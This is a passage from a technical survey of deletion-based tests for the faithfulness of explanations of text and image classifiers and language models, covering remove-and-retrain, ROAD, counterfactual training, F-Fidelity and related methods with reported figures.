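To address this, Feng and colleagues trained the models further to give low-confidence answers to such remnants. The average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. This supports their diagnosis of overconfidence, although the reduced questions were still very short.

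### Do large language models cope better?

The training data of large language models includes plenty of broken text, such as search queries and hasty notes, so deletions may disturb them less. Some evidence supports this. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) removed the least valuable 20 percent of the prompt, and most of the models it tested did about as well as before on four tasks. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts that contained worked examples as far as possible while preserving the content of the output. On average, it removed 86 percent of the characters for Llama-3.3-70B, 52 percent for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and only 44 percent for Mistral-Small-24B, so size can't be the only factor.

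These figures show how much a well-chosen cut can remove, but we can infer little from them about random cuts. As with input reduction, a model that gives the same answer from a seventh of its prompt may have made good use of the remaining text, or it might have given that answer without it.

Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) cut less carefully in *CAVEWOMAN*, removing articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar small words from test questions before giving them to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell a lot, and most of the commercial models wrote longer answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 2.7 times as many questions right when it had to answer in this clipped style as when the questions were written in it. But the experiment doesn't show whether the models did worse because the wording was strange or because information was lost. Small words can carry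 necessary information. Without "before" and "after", for instance, a question about the order of two events may have no answer.

The best way to remove a word also seems to be different for these models. BERT and RoBERTa learned language by filling in masked words, so a MASK token is at least familiar to them, while chatbots learned by predicting the next token. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested a small chatbot, Gemma-2b-instruct, on altered film reviews. They counted a review as out-of-distribution if the model found it less probable than 99 percent of the originals. The ranges below come from three methods of choosing which words to replace:

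| Replacement | Share of reviews out-of-distribution |
|---|---|
| Special token | 93–100% |
| Attention mask | 63–81% |
| Deletion | 20–81% |
| Fluent rewriting by another model | 1–11% |

The two methods that worked best for BERT do worse here than plain deletion. For a version of Gemma trained to classify the reviews, nearly all the figures were below 2 percent, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the specialized model has lost some of its ability to tell normal text from broken text, which they mention as an effect of such training. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) notes that, in large amounts, even blank filler such as spaces or masked tokens lowers the accuracy of language models by itself.

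*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) rejects all methods that alter the input, arguing that the altered input is out-of-distribution. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, still use such methods but run every test in two ways. They keep the 20 percent of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, and either delete the rest or replace them with random tokens from other texts. Then they count how often the explanation's tokens preserve the prediction better than a random selection of the same size, so chance level is 50 percent.

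They tested seven language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. For Llama-3.2 on pairs of sentences, attention weights beat random selections 86 percent of the time with deletion but only 43 percent with random replacements, so the same explanation looks very good by one test and worse than chance by the other. For Qwen on the same task, both tests gave about 77 percent. Switching methods moved the result across their 55 percent threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. There is no simple correction, because deletion tended to give higher figures than replacement on short texts but lower ones for most models on long film reviews. Random replacement also produces abnormal English, such as "gorgeous a seductive an", so it can't serve as the standard, and neither result deserves much trust when the two tests disagree.

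Basu and Chakraborty also tested ten larger models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 3, by removing steps from their written reasoning. Verdicts based on the raw ERASER scores disagreed with verdicts based on random selections in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the ERASER score was favorable. In one case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 19 percent of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that removing anything degrades the output. That is plausible, but if every step depends on the one before, removing a random step also removes something the model needs.

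A random baseline cancels the harm common to all deletions of the same size. It is less clear that it helps when missing text pushes a model toward a particular answer. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier of brain scans that drifts toward "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image are blacked out, even with the tumor still visible. In such a model, almost any part of the image will seem to support a diagnosis of "tumor". The paper also studies this bias in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by replacing words in medical exam questions with a meaningless string. A simple adjustment to a model's output scores consistently reduced the bias across images, text and tables, which suggests that the bias is often fairly superficial.

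*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes two complications that chatbots add and BERT classifiers didn't have. A chatbot may have learned the answer in training, so its prediction can stay the same even after all the evidence is deleted from the prompt. It may also refuse to answer a prompt that looks unnatural. If the researcher is measuring the probability of "yes", a refusal lowers it just as deleting a decisive word would.

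## What does a model retrained on reduced inputs show?

Retraining a model on reduced inputs shows how much information about the right answer is left in them. Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Because the new model is trained on inputs with parts removed, such inputs are no longer out-of-distribution, and a drop in accuracy should come from lost information.

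### Remove and retrain

ROAR has five steps:

1. Train a model on the original data. Use it to rank the features of every example, in the training set as well as the test set, from most to least important.
2. In every example, replace the top share of features, say 10 percent, with a fixed value that carries no information. For photographs, Hooker and colleagues used the average of each color channel.
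3. Train a new model of the same design from scratch on the altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and train several models for each, because results vary a little between runs.
5. Do the same with features removed at random. A good ranking lowers accuracy more than random removal does.

On the artificial data with 16 features, the worst possible ranking had looked good without retraining, but once the model was retrained, accuracy stayed flat until all twelve uninformative features were gone. ROAR therefore correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

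Hooker and colleagues then ran ROAR on ImageNet and on photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and dishes (Food 101). They tested 18 ranking methods at five shares of pixels between 10 and 90 percent, and trained five networks for each combination. They also ran the reverse test, "keep and retrain" (KAR), which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the others, so higher accuracy indicates a better ranking. The two tests used 540 altered datasets and 2,700 networks in total.

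Three of the methods were basic. The gradient measures how fast the model's output changes as a pixel changes. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but drops negative signals as they pass back through the network. The other methods mostly combine 15 noisy copies of a basic one. SmoothGrad averages the copies, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. The controls were an edge detector and a random ranking, neither of which uses the model.

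With a random 90 percent of the pixels gone, retrained networks kept much of their accuracy on the other two datasets as well, with 68.4 percent on the dishes (down from 84.5) and 38.1 on the birds (from 66.7). These are some of the results for ImageNet, where accuracy on untouched photographs was 76.7 percent:

| Ranking | Accuracy with the top 90% removed (lower is better) | Accuracy with only the top 10% kept (higher is better) |
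|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (of the gradient) | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad (of the gradient) | 10.4 | 53.4 |

At 90 percent removal, all three basic methods did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets. Plain SmoothGrad did not improve on them. When it was applied to the gradient, removing the 90 percent of pixels it ranked highest in the bird photographs left accuracy at 65.0 percent, barely below accuracy on the unaltered photographs. The basic methods did a little better when fewer pixels were removed, and Guided Backprop narrowly beat the random ranking at 10 percent. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared beat the random ranking by a wide margin.

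On KAR, unlike removal, the three basic methods beat random, and VarGrad, which did best at removal, comes last. Hooker and colleagues put KAR in an appendix because most methods scored similarly on it, but the KAR and removal results are puzzling when taken together. Removing the top 90 percent of pixels leaves the bottom 10 percent. For Integrated Gradients, a network trained on that bottom tenth reaches 68.2 percent accuracy, compared with 70.4 percent for the top tenth and only about 63.5 percent for a random tenth. Neither a bad ranking nor a reversed one explains this, since both ends of a bad ranking should do no better than a random tenth, and the top tenth of a reversed ranking should do poorly.

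### Ranking the words again after each round

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text by replacing words with MASK tokens, which keeps the text the same length. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the original model relied on "great", a correct ranking puts "great" first. But a model retrained without that word can learn from "liked" and be just as accurate, which makes the correct ranking look useless.

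Their version, Recursive ROAR, therefore ranks the words again after each round of retraining. The new model relies on "liked", so a good method now ranks "liked" first, and the next round masks it. Words already masked stay masked. On the artificial data with 16 features, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal, but ordinary ROAR did not. With long hospital records that mention the same facts many times, the gradient beat random removal only under Recursive ROAR.

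To get a single number, Madsen and colleagues plot accuracy against the share of words masked and compare areas:

score = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked)

A method scores 100 percent if it removes all the useful information in the first round, and zero if it is no better than random. The experiments covered eight datasets and used RoBERTa and an older network, an LSTM with a single layer of attention. The table shows three of the datasets, and each result is an average over five runs. Attention has no score for RoBERTa because there is no agreed way to combine the model's many sets of attention weights into one ranking.

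| Task and model | Attention | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | – | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs, LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Three-fact questions, LSTM | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 |
| Three-fact questions, RoBERTa | – | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method did best in every case. Integrated Gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as the gradient, and it was much worse on questions that require combining three facts. Accuracy usually fell most when the first 10 or 20 percent of the words were masked, which suggests that the methods pick out the most important words fairly well and order the rest almost at random. Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one method in general, and that researchers have to measure each one for their own model and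 task.

### Training on the rationale alone

Retraining can also produce a model that is guaranteed to use only the words in its rationale. Jain and colleagues proposed a procedure for this, called FRESH, in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). An ordinary classifier supplies importance scores for the words, for example from attention or gradients. These scores determine a short snippet of each text, and an independent classifier learns to predict the label from the snippets alone. Jain and colleagues call the result "faithful by construction" because the second classifier never has access to the rest of the text.

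FRESH can lose very little accuracy. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports a score of 97.1 on Yelp reviews for a FRESH classifier trained on the words that DeepLift ranked highest, compared with 96.9 for a model trained on the full text. Those words are enough for the classifier trained on them, but the original classifier may not have relied on them. Jain and colleagues say that the importance scores need not be faithful.

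Another, subtler problem is that the choice of snippet can itself carry information. The second classifier sees only the snippet, but something else chose it after reading the whole text.

### How a selection can give away the label

Madsen and colleagues explain this with the word "and", which is slightly more common in positive film reviews. If the word appears in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones, guessing "positive" whenever it appears and "negative" otherwise is right 60 percent of the time.

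Now suppose an importance method marks "and" as evidence for the positive label. ROAR removes it from the positive reviews. In the negative reviews the word is not evidence for the label, so it stays:

| | Positive reviews with "and" | Negative reviews with "and" | Best accuracy from "and" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% |
| After removal | None | 40 of 100 | 70% |

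After removal, the 40 reviews that still contain "and" are all negative. A new model can label those 40 correctly, label the other 160 positive and be right about 100 of them, for a total of 140 out of 200. Removing the word made the task easier because the removal depended on the label. Madsen and colleagues saw signs of this effect on the three-fact questions, where RoBERTa's accuracy rose slightly when the share of masked words reached 60 percent.

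In a removal test, such a leak raises the new model's accuracy, which makes a ranking look worse than it is. Madsen and colleagues argue that a leak can't make a ranking look better. In KAR and FRESH, a leak does make a ranking look better than it is, because high accuracy counts in the ranking's favor. A selector that used punctuation as a code, as in the earlier example of full stops and commas, would give a FRESH classifier high accuracy even if the selected text contained no evidence for the label. A good KAR or FRESH result is therefore weaker evidence than an equally good ROAR result, unless something rules out such a code.

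The EVAL-X test is designed to rule this out. Its model is trained with random masks that have no connection with the label, so it cannot learn from them that a lone comma means "negative". In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed that networks that learn to select the important features of any input in one pass can encode the prediction in their selections. Such networks can also leave out features that matter only because they determine which other features are relevant. Jethani and colleagues also built a selector, REAL-X, whose training mirrors the evaluation. On images, it scored better on EVAL-X than its rivals, though a method trained in the same way as it is tested has an advantage. They also had radiologists rank explanations of chest X-rays.

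Random masks prevent private codes, but not the trick Hsia and colleagues used, which was to select words typical of the predicted label.

### Features that count against the label

The same mechanism helps explain the puzzle about Integrated Gradients. A negative importance score means that a feature counts against the predicted label. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so after 90 percent removal, the tenth with the most negative scores remains. Strongly negative features are often very informative. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call this the "Sign issue" in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*.

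Their clearest example uses handwritten digits. Part of a 7 looks like a 1, and those pixels may get negative scores because they fit a 1 better. ROAR then leaves them in the 7s but removes the same stroke from the real 1s, where it is the main evidence for the label. A new model can then learn that a stroke shaped like a 1 indicates a 7, just as "and" came to indicate a negative review.

A feature can even get a negative score for a label it supports. Classifiers compute a raw score for each label and then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose a classifier is choosing between the digits 7 and 1. If a stroke raises the raw score for 7 by one point and the raw score for 1 by three, the probability of 7 falls.

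One remedy is to rank features by the size of their scores and ignore the sign. Hooker and colleagues had already done the equivalent by squaring the scores of the basic methods, and all three went from worse than random to slightly better than random. This is good evidence that the sign caused at least part of the poor results. The sign does not explain the very large lead of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, since squaring alone brought only small gains.

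Cai and colleagues prefer to bring back KAR, under the name KEAR. They blame Hooker and colleagues' low opinion of it on a comparison that mixed signed and unsigned scores. These are their results for Integrated Gradients when 10 percent of the pixels remain:

| Images | Random pixels remain | Top pixels removed (lower is better) | Top pixels kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 78.6 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
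| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 63.3 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
| Larger photographs (STL10) | 60.2 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

In the keeping test, Integrated Gradients beat the gradient and SmoothGrad on all three datasets. In the removal test, it came last of the three on the digits and first on the larger photographs. Cai and colleagues take the steadier ranking as a sign that keeping is the better test, partly because theory had led them to expect Integrated Gradients to win. That is uncomfortably circular, since the test is meant to find out whether the theory holds for real models. In their favor, a faster version of the keeping test did contradict the theory once, when Integrated Gradients was hardly distinguishable from random for an ImageNet model called SwinT. They still don't separate the information in the kept pixels from the information in their arrangement, and a leak through the arrangement would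 raise every figure in the last column.

### What the shape of the gaps reveals

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the arrangement of the removed pixels reveals about the correct answer. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good importance method marks the object, and ROAR blanks it out. The retrained model can still use the position of the blank patch to answer correctly, so its accuracy stays high and the good method gets a bad score.

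For one importance method, a network trained only on masks of CIFAR-10 images reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images. The masks are black-and-white maps of which pixels the method selected, with no image content.

Rong and colleagues split the information that an altered image carries about the label into three terms:

information in the altered image = information in the remaining pixels, given the mask + information in the mask − correction

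The correction is the information the mask would add for someone who already had the altered image. If every removed pixel has the same gray value, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the correction is zero and the mask's information counts in full. Rong and colleagues confirmed that a small network could identify the replaced pixels almost without error.

The ROAD test, short for "remove and debias", makes the gaps left by missing pixels hard to see. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, counting direct neighbors twice as much as diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Where neighboring pixels are also missing, it solves for all their values together.

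Better filling made the results far more consistent. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed gray value, the ranking of eight importance methods from removing the most important pixels first had a correlation of −0.01 with the ranking from removing the least important first. The new filling raised that correlation to 0.61. Retraining also made much less difference to the rankings. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which reduced the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

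Cai and colleagues object that many importance methods measure a feature against a particular blank value, so a test that fills the gaps with something else makes a different comparison from the one the method explains. Text poses a further difficulty because words have no average to fill a gap with. A MASK token makes the gap fully visible, so the tests by Madsen and colleagues are fully exposed to this kind of leak. The nearest equivalent to ROAD's filling is to predict the missing words with another model, which may put back the evidence the researcher wanted to remove.

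### Blurry maps score better

Even ROAD rewards a pattern of marked pixels that has nothing to do with the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. With half the pixels removed, a retrained network reached 71.0 percent accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2 percent when they formed one rectangle. With 90 percent removed, the accuracies were 62.0 and 5.3 percent. A network can infer a scattered missing pixel from its neighbors, but it can't infer a bird's whole head that way. An importance method could therefore do well in ROAR just by marking pixels in clumps.

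They tested this by blurring the importance maps before using them. The blur has no access to the model or the image, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality it can't add information about the model. For a fixed image *X*, let *Z* stand for the model and the importance method, *A* for the original map and *B* for the blurred one. Then

*I*(*Z*; *B* | *X*) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *A* | *X*)

where *I* measures how much one thing tells us about another. A blurred map is at best as informative about the model as the original. If ROAR measured that information, blurring should never help.

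Blurring the maps nearly always improved their scores. Song and colleagues made 81 comparisons, covering three datasets, nine kinds of map and three shares of removed pixels. One kind of blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and another kind in 74. For ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76. Many of the improvements were small, but the smoothness of the maps explained 82 to 95 percent of the variation in accuracy between methods.

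This casts doubt on the best result in the original experiments. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels, but their experiments had no control that removed random blocks. Some of the two methods' large lead probably comes from the shape of the removed regions. Song and colleagues tested only images, but a similar bias is plausible for text, because a reader can often guess a missing word but rarely a missing sentence. A rationale made of whole phrases should at least be compared with random phrases of the same length.

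### Information in the data and use by the model

Suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the color of the first. A badly trained model uses only the second pixel, so the correct explanation of this model marks that pixel. ROAR removes it and trains a new model, which learns to use the first pixel and reaches 100 percent accuracy, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. A rule that always marks the first pixel, whatever the model does, lowers accuracy to 50 percent and gets the best possible score. Song and colleagues use a similar example to prove that an explanation can lose all its information about the model and still improve its ROAR score.

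Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the ranking, but they argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. That is reasonable when the original model is accurate and random removal lowers accuracy much less, but it is still an inference about one model from the behavior of another. Madsen and colleagues state that Recursive ROAR evaluates a type of model and can't evaluate a particular one.

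RoBERTa normally labels 91 percent of Madsen and colleagues' sentence pairs correctly. When they masked the whole first sentence of each pair and retrained the model, it still labeled 71 percent correctly, about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. This shows that the second sentence contains a lot of information about the label, but not whether the original RoBERTa, which had both sentences, relied on the second sentence alone or compared the two.

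Retraining less of the model keeps it closer to the original. Cai and colleagues also tried adjusting only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label. The other layers are frozen and still process the image as the original model did, so the result is better evidence about that model. This method used a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, making it about 100 times faster than full retraining. But the frozen layers never adapt to the missing pixels. On CIFAR-10 with a random 10 percent of the pixels left, accuracy was 19.1 percent with only the final layer adjusted and 63.3 percent with full retraining, so much of the out-of-distribution problem remains.

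None of these versions can show which parts of a single input the original model relied on. ROAR produces one accuracy figure for a whole test set at each level of removal. If removing the top-ranked words from thousands of reviews makes new classifiers much worse, those words generally carry information about the verdict. But the original classifier may still have called one particular review negative because of its two-star rating, and the word "dreadful" in the next line may have made no difference.

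## Can a model be prepared so that deletion tests on it are valid?

ROAR trains new classifiers for each ranking, so its results describe those classifiers and not the original one. A developer can avoid this by training a model on texts with random words missing, putting that same model into use, and later deleting words from its inputs to test explanations. The model has then already been trained on texts with gaps, and the test can apply to a single input.

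### Counterfactual Training

Hase and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Training. Each batch of training texts goes through four steps:

1. Copy every text.
2. Choose at random whether a copy keeps 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of its words.
3. Choose that many words at random and remove the others, using the same method of removal as in the later tests.
4. Give each copy the label of its original, and train on originals and copies together.

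In step 4, a review whose only negative word was "dreadful" is still labeled negative after that word is masked. Hase and colleagues justify this by arguing that an ideal model would learn to use whatever evidence is left, while allowing for the missing evidence. Their single-word classifier shows why this helps. Its two versions happened to react differently to a lone MASK token. If half the words in the dictionary are negative, training on masked copies should push both versions toward 0.50 confidence that MASK is negative. Masking "dreadful" would then lower confidence by 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48 in each, instead of by 0.08 in one and 0.78 in the other.

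The training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest loss was 1.5 points, on reports of clinical trials, and there was none on fact checking. When Hase and colleagues removed random words, the prepared classifiers were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and how the words were removed no longer made much difference.

The ERASER scores mostly got worse. These are the results for rationales found by random search:

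| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary → prepared (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness, ordinary → prepared (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | −0.02 → 0.15 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Yes-or-no questions | −0.01 → −0.03 | 0.56 → 0.32 |
| Clinical trials | −0.17 → −0.13 | 0.43 → 0.26 |
| Fact checking | −0.02 → −0.01 | 0.32 → 0.19 |
| Reading comprehension | −0.07 → −0.06 | 0.35 → 0.22 |
| Film reviews | −0.01 → 0.03 | 0.56 → 0.49 |

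Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, while sufficiency changed a lot only for the sentence pairs. Hase and colleagues warn against using these scores as a reason to prefer ordinary models. They attribute the scores to accidental reactions to strange inputs.

The training texts still differ from the test texts in two ways. The copies keep at most half of their words, whereas comprehensiveness tests keep between 50 and 95 percent. The copies lose words at random, whereas a test removes the words an explanation picked out. Hase and colleagues considered training on real explanations instead, but that could require up to 1,000 times as many model runs, and the explanations would keep changing as the model learned. When they tried it in the last pass through the data, the scores sometimes resembled those of ordinary models, which suggests the training had not made the models as robust.

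### Predicting the next word from fragments

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, independently developed a similar method for GPT-2, an early relative of today's chatbots. They wanted the smallest set of earlier words from which the model would still predict the same next word. This requires the model's probabilities for texts with gaps. In principle, they follow from its probabilities for complete texts. For a three-word text with the second word missing, one averages over every word *k* that could fill the gap:

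*p*(third | first) = Σ *p*(third | first, *k*) × *p*(*k* | first)

Longer gaps allow far too many combinations, so Vafa and colleagues trained the model to give the right probability directly. They first tried this on an artificial language. Each text consists of 17 random zeros and ones, an equals sign, and then whichever digit is more common. If only one of the 17 digits is visible and it is a 1, the probability that the answer is 1 should be about 0.60. A model trained with digits missing learned to reflect this kind of uncertainty, while one trained only on complete texts did not.

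GPT-2 also handled fragments poorly. If its only input was the word "the" at any position except the first, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". To fix this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further, using full texts half the time. The other half of the time, they first picked a length between 1 and 1,024 tokens, then kept that many tokens at random. Had they instead made every possible subset of 1,024 tokens equally likely, 99 percent of the subsets would have contained between 464 and 560 tokens, and the model would almost never have trained on short ones.

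The training took 15 hours on one graphics processor and did not make GPT-2 worse at predicting words in full texts. Vafa and colleagues tested it on prompts that contain a digression. In one, a traveler lands in Japan, talks about a bad dream and then mentions staying in the capital, which GPT-2 completes with "Tokyo". They built each rationale by repeatedly adding the word that most raised the probability of the model's answer, until that answer became the top prediction. The average rationale shrank from 13.1 tokens before the training to 7.1 after, and the share of rationales with nothing from the digression rose from 30 to 43 percent. Some of the extra words before the training may only have made the fragment look more like normal text.

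### Checking that masked texts are familiar

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) leave half the texts in each training batch intact and mask a random share of the words, from 0 to 100 percent, in each of the others. They found no loss of accuracy with RoBERTa on 16 datasets, though training took about twice as many passes through the data. Unlike the version trained this way, ordinary RoBERTa did worse than always guessing the most common label when every word was masked.

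Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the masked texts had become familiar to the model. The test, called MaSF, records the values inside the model for randomly masked texts, then calculates how unusual the values for a new text are. They applied it to texts masked according to each explanation method, because such masks are not random. Only the prepared models passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the texts were familiar, because a statistical test of this kind can only find evidence that a text is unfamiliar.

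The Recursive ROAR score, whose intended maximum is 100, can be computed on the prepared model without retraining. On film reviews, ranking words by the gradient scored 40. Masking each word alone and ranking words by how much they supported the prediction scored 171, and searching directly for the best ranking scored 187.

Scores above 100 are possible because an explanation can remove only the words that support the correct label and leave those that count against it, so the model does worse than guessing. The model was trained with random masking, where the visible words are a fair sample of the text, but here they are a very biased one. A text can therefore pass the test for familiarity and still mislead the model. This is partly intended in a comprehensiveness test, but it means a large fall in performance does not show that the remaining words lack evidence.

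Madsen and colleagues believe that the preparation also makes explanations more faithful. They could not test this directly because they consider the score invalid for an ordinary RoBERTa, so they had no baseline.

### Preparing a copy

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) leave the original model unchanged and train a copy on inputs with up to 10 percent of the features missing at random. They never remove more than 10 percent during a test. For a 200-word text, the limit is 20 words. If the rationale has 60 words, the method would normally remove a random half of them, but because of the limit it removes only 20. It repeats this 50 times with random selections and compares the copy's average accuracy with its accuracy on the full text. The same copy can be used to test every explanation method, and its random masks can't leak the label as ROAR's can.

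To check whether F-Fidelity ranks explanations correctly, Zheng and colleagues started with a good explanation and replaced more and more of it with noise, so they knew the correct order. The table shows how well each test recovered that order by removing the features marked as important. A value of 1 means the correct order and −1 the exact reverse. The original explanations came from GradCAM, which marks regions of an image, and SmoothGrad-Squared.

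| Test | Small photographs, GradCAM | Small photographs, SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.81 | 0.68 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | 0.66 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

For GradCAM, ROAR ranked the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order, with noisier ones above better ones. On text, plain removal did about as well as F-Fidelity, and Zheng and colleagues recommend plain removal there, as the simpler test. That is encouraging for deletion tests on text, but telling an explanation from a noisier version of itself is much easier than choosing between two good methods. The text models were also small, and a test can rank explanations correctly even when the size of each score is wrong.

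### Is it still the right model?

The main objection to these methods is that the prepared model is not the one people wanted to explain. This applies most to F-Fidelity, because its score comes from a copy that nobody uses. For the other three methods, a good reply is that deploying the prepared model makes the tested and deployed models the same, as Madsen and colleagues explicitly argue.

The reply works for a developer who plans ahead, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to find out why a model already in use turned down a loan application. Madsen and colleagues accept this limitation and note that laws increasingly require developers to think about explanations before deployment.

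Preparing a model for deletion tests can lower its accuracy, and it may also change which words the model relies on. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", an ordinary classifier can rely on "great" alone. A classifier often trained with "great" deleted will probably learn to use "liked" as well, so deleting "great" will matter less. The test would be accurate for the prepared model, but that model would use different evidence from the ordinary one. Hase and colleagues attribute the fall in comprehensiveness they observed to the removal of accidental reactions, but some of it could come from the prepared model's use of additional evidence. Their experiments don't separate these two causes.

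### Filling the gaps with plausible text

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and make the altered text look normal. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, replace a word with every word that BERT considers likely in its place, and average the classifier's predictions:

confidence without the word = Σ (probability of replacement *w*) × (confidence with *w* in the gap)

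In their example, a classifier rates the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" as positive with a confidence of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a blank token lowers confidence to 0.890, which makes the comma look fairly important, but replacing it with the word "a" lowers confidence only to 0.977. On average, neutral words got an importance of 0.053 by this method and 0.175 with a blank token, so the method seems to remove a good deal of noise.

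The drawback is again that replacements can restore the deleted evidence, since the original word is itself one of the candidates, as the comma is in this example, and so are its synonyms. Suppose a classifier is 0.95 confident that a review is negative with "dreadful" or a similar word in the gap, and 0.25 confident with a positive word there. If the rest of the review gives no hint, BERT might divide the probability equally between negative and positive words:

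0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.60

If the next sentence complains about the acting, BERT might give negative words 80 percent:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.81

The fall for "dreadful" is 0.35 in one case and 0.14 in the other, although the classifier reacts to the words in the gap the same way in both. The method measures what a word adds beyond what BERT could have guessed from the other words. That is worth measuring, but a low score doesn't mean that the classifier ignores the word.

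Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mask the 10 percent of tokens that an explanation ranks highest. They then tell a second language model to fill the gaps with text that supports a specified different label, so that it doesn't restore the old evidence. If the prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10 percent, up to half of the text. A better explanation should change the prediction with fewer masked tokens. For a version of Gemma trained on short film reviews, changing the prediction took an average of 33.5 percent of the tokens with a simple gradient ranking, 44.6 percent with a random one, and 45.7 percent with Integrated Gradients.

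This adds evidence instead of restoring it. The second model could write "terrible" in a gap where the original word was "new", and the prediction might change even though the classifier had not used "new". Comparing the results with random rankings corrects for some of this, but the test still measures both where new words can change the prediction and which old words supported it. Cai and colleagues object more generally that researchers lose precise control over the change when a generative model makes the replacements.

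### What is feasible for very large models?

The largest model prepared in these experiments was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and is tiny by today's standards. Vafa and colleagues' method needs only ordinary unlabeled text, so in principle it suits much larger models of the same type. However, a chatbot would be harder to check afterwards than a classifier, which has one task and a single accuracy figure. The chatbot's developer would have to check that training on fragments had not damaged any of its many abilities.

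Madsen and colleagues expect chatbots to be harder to prepare than RoBERTa. They suggest adding random masks to a chatbot's input while continuing to train it to predict the next token. For classification, one could also convert the chatbot into a masked model like RoBERTa. Their simplest suggestion is to leave the weights unchanged and explain in the prompt that a marker such as "REDACTED" stands for missing text. This is the only option for someone who can prompt a model but can't train it. However, the model may not treat the marker as intended, and the added instruction may itself affect the answer.

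Running the deletion test directly is much easier. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does this on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The test replaces whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with those ranked most important, and tracks the probability of the model's original output. The paper's own method won all 40 comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter models on two datasets. The comparison is fair in that the test does the same kind of damage to the prompt for every method, but a token that normally marks the end of a text is unusual in the middle of a prompt. The results are therefore better evidence of which method ranks sentences best than of how much any one sentence matters.

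Zheng and colleagues offer a useful preliminary check for models that nobody can retrain: remove random parts of the input and see how quickly accuracy falls. If it falls steeply when only a few words are missing, plain deletion scores are hard to trust. If it barely falls, the model may handle missing words well, or it may be able to answer the questions without the text. Running the same questions with no text would help distinguish these cases.

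## How are the steps of a written rationale tested?

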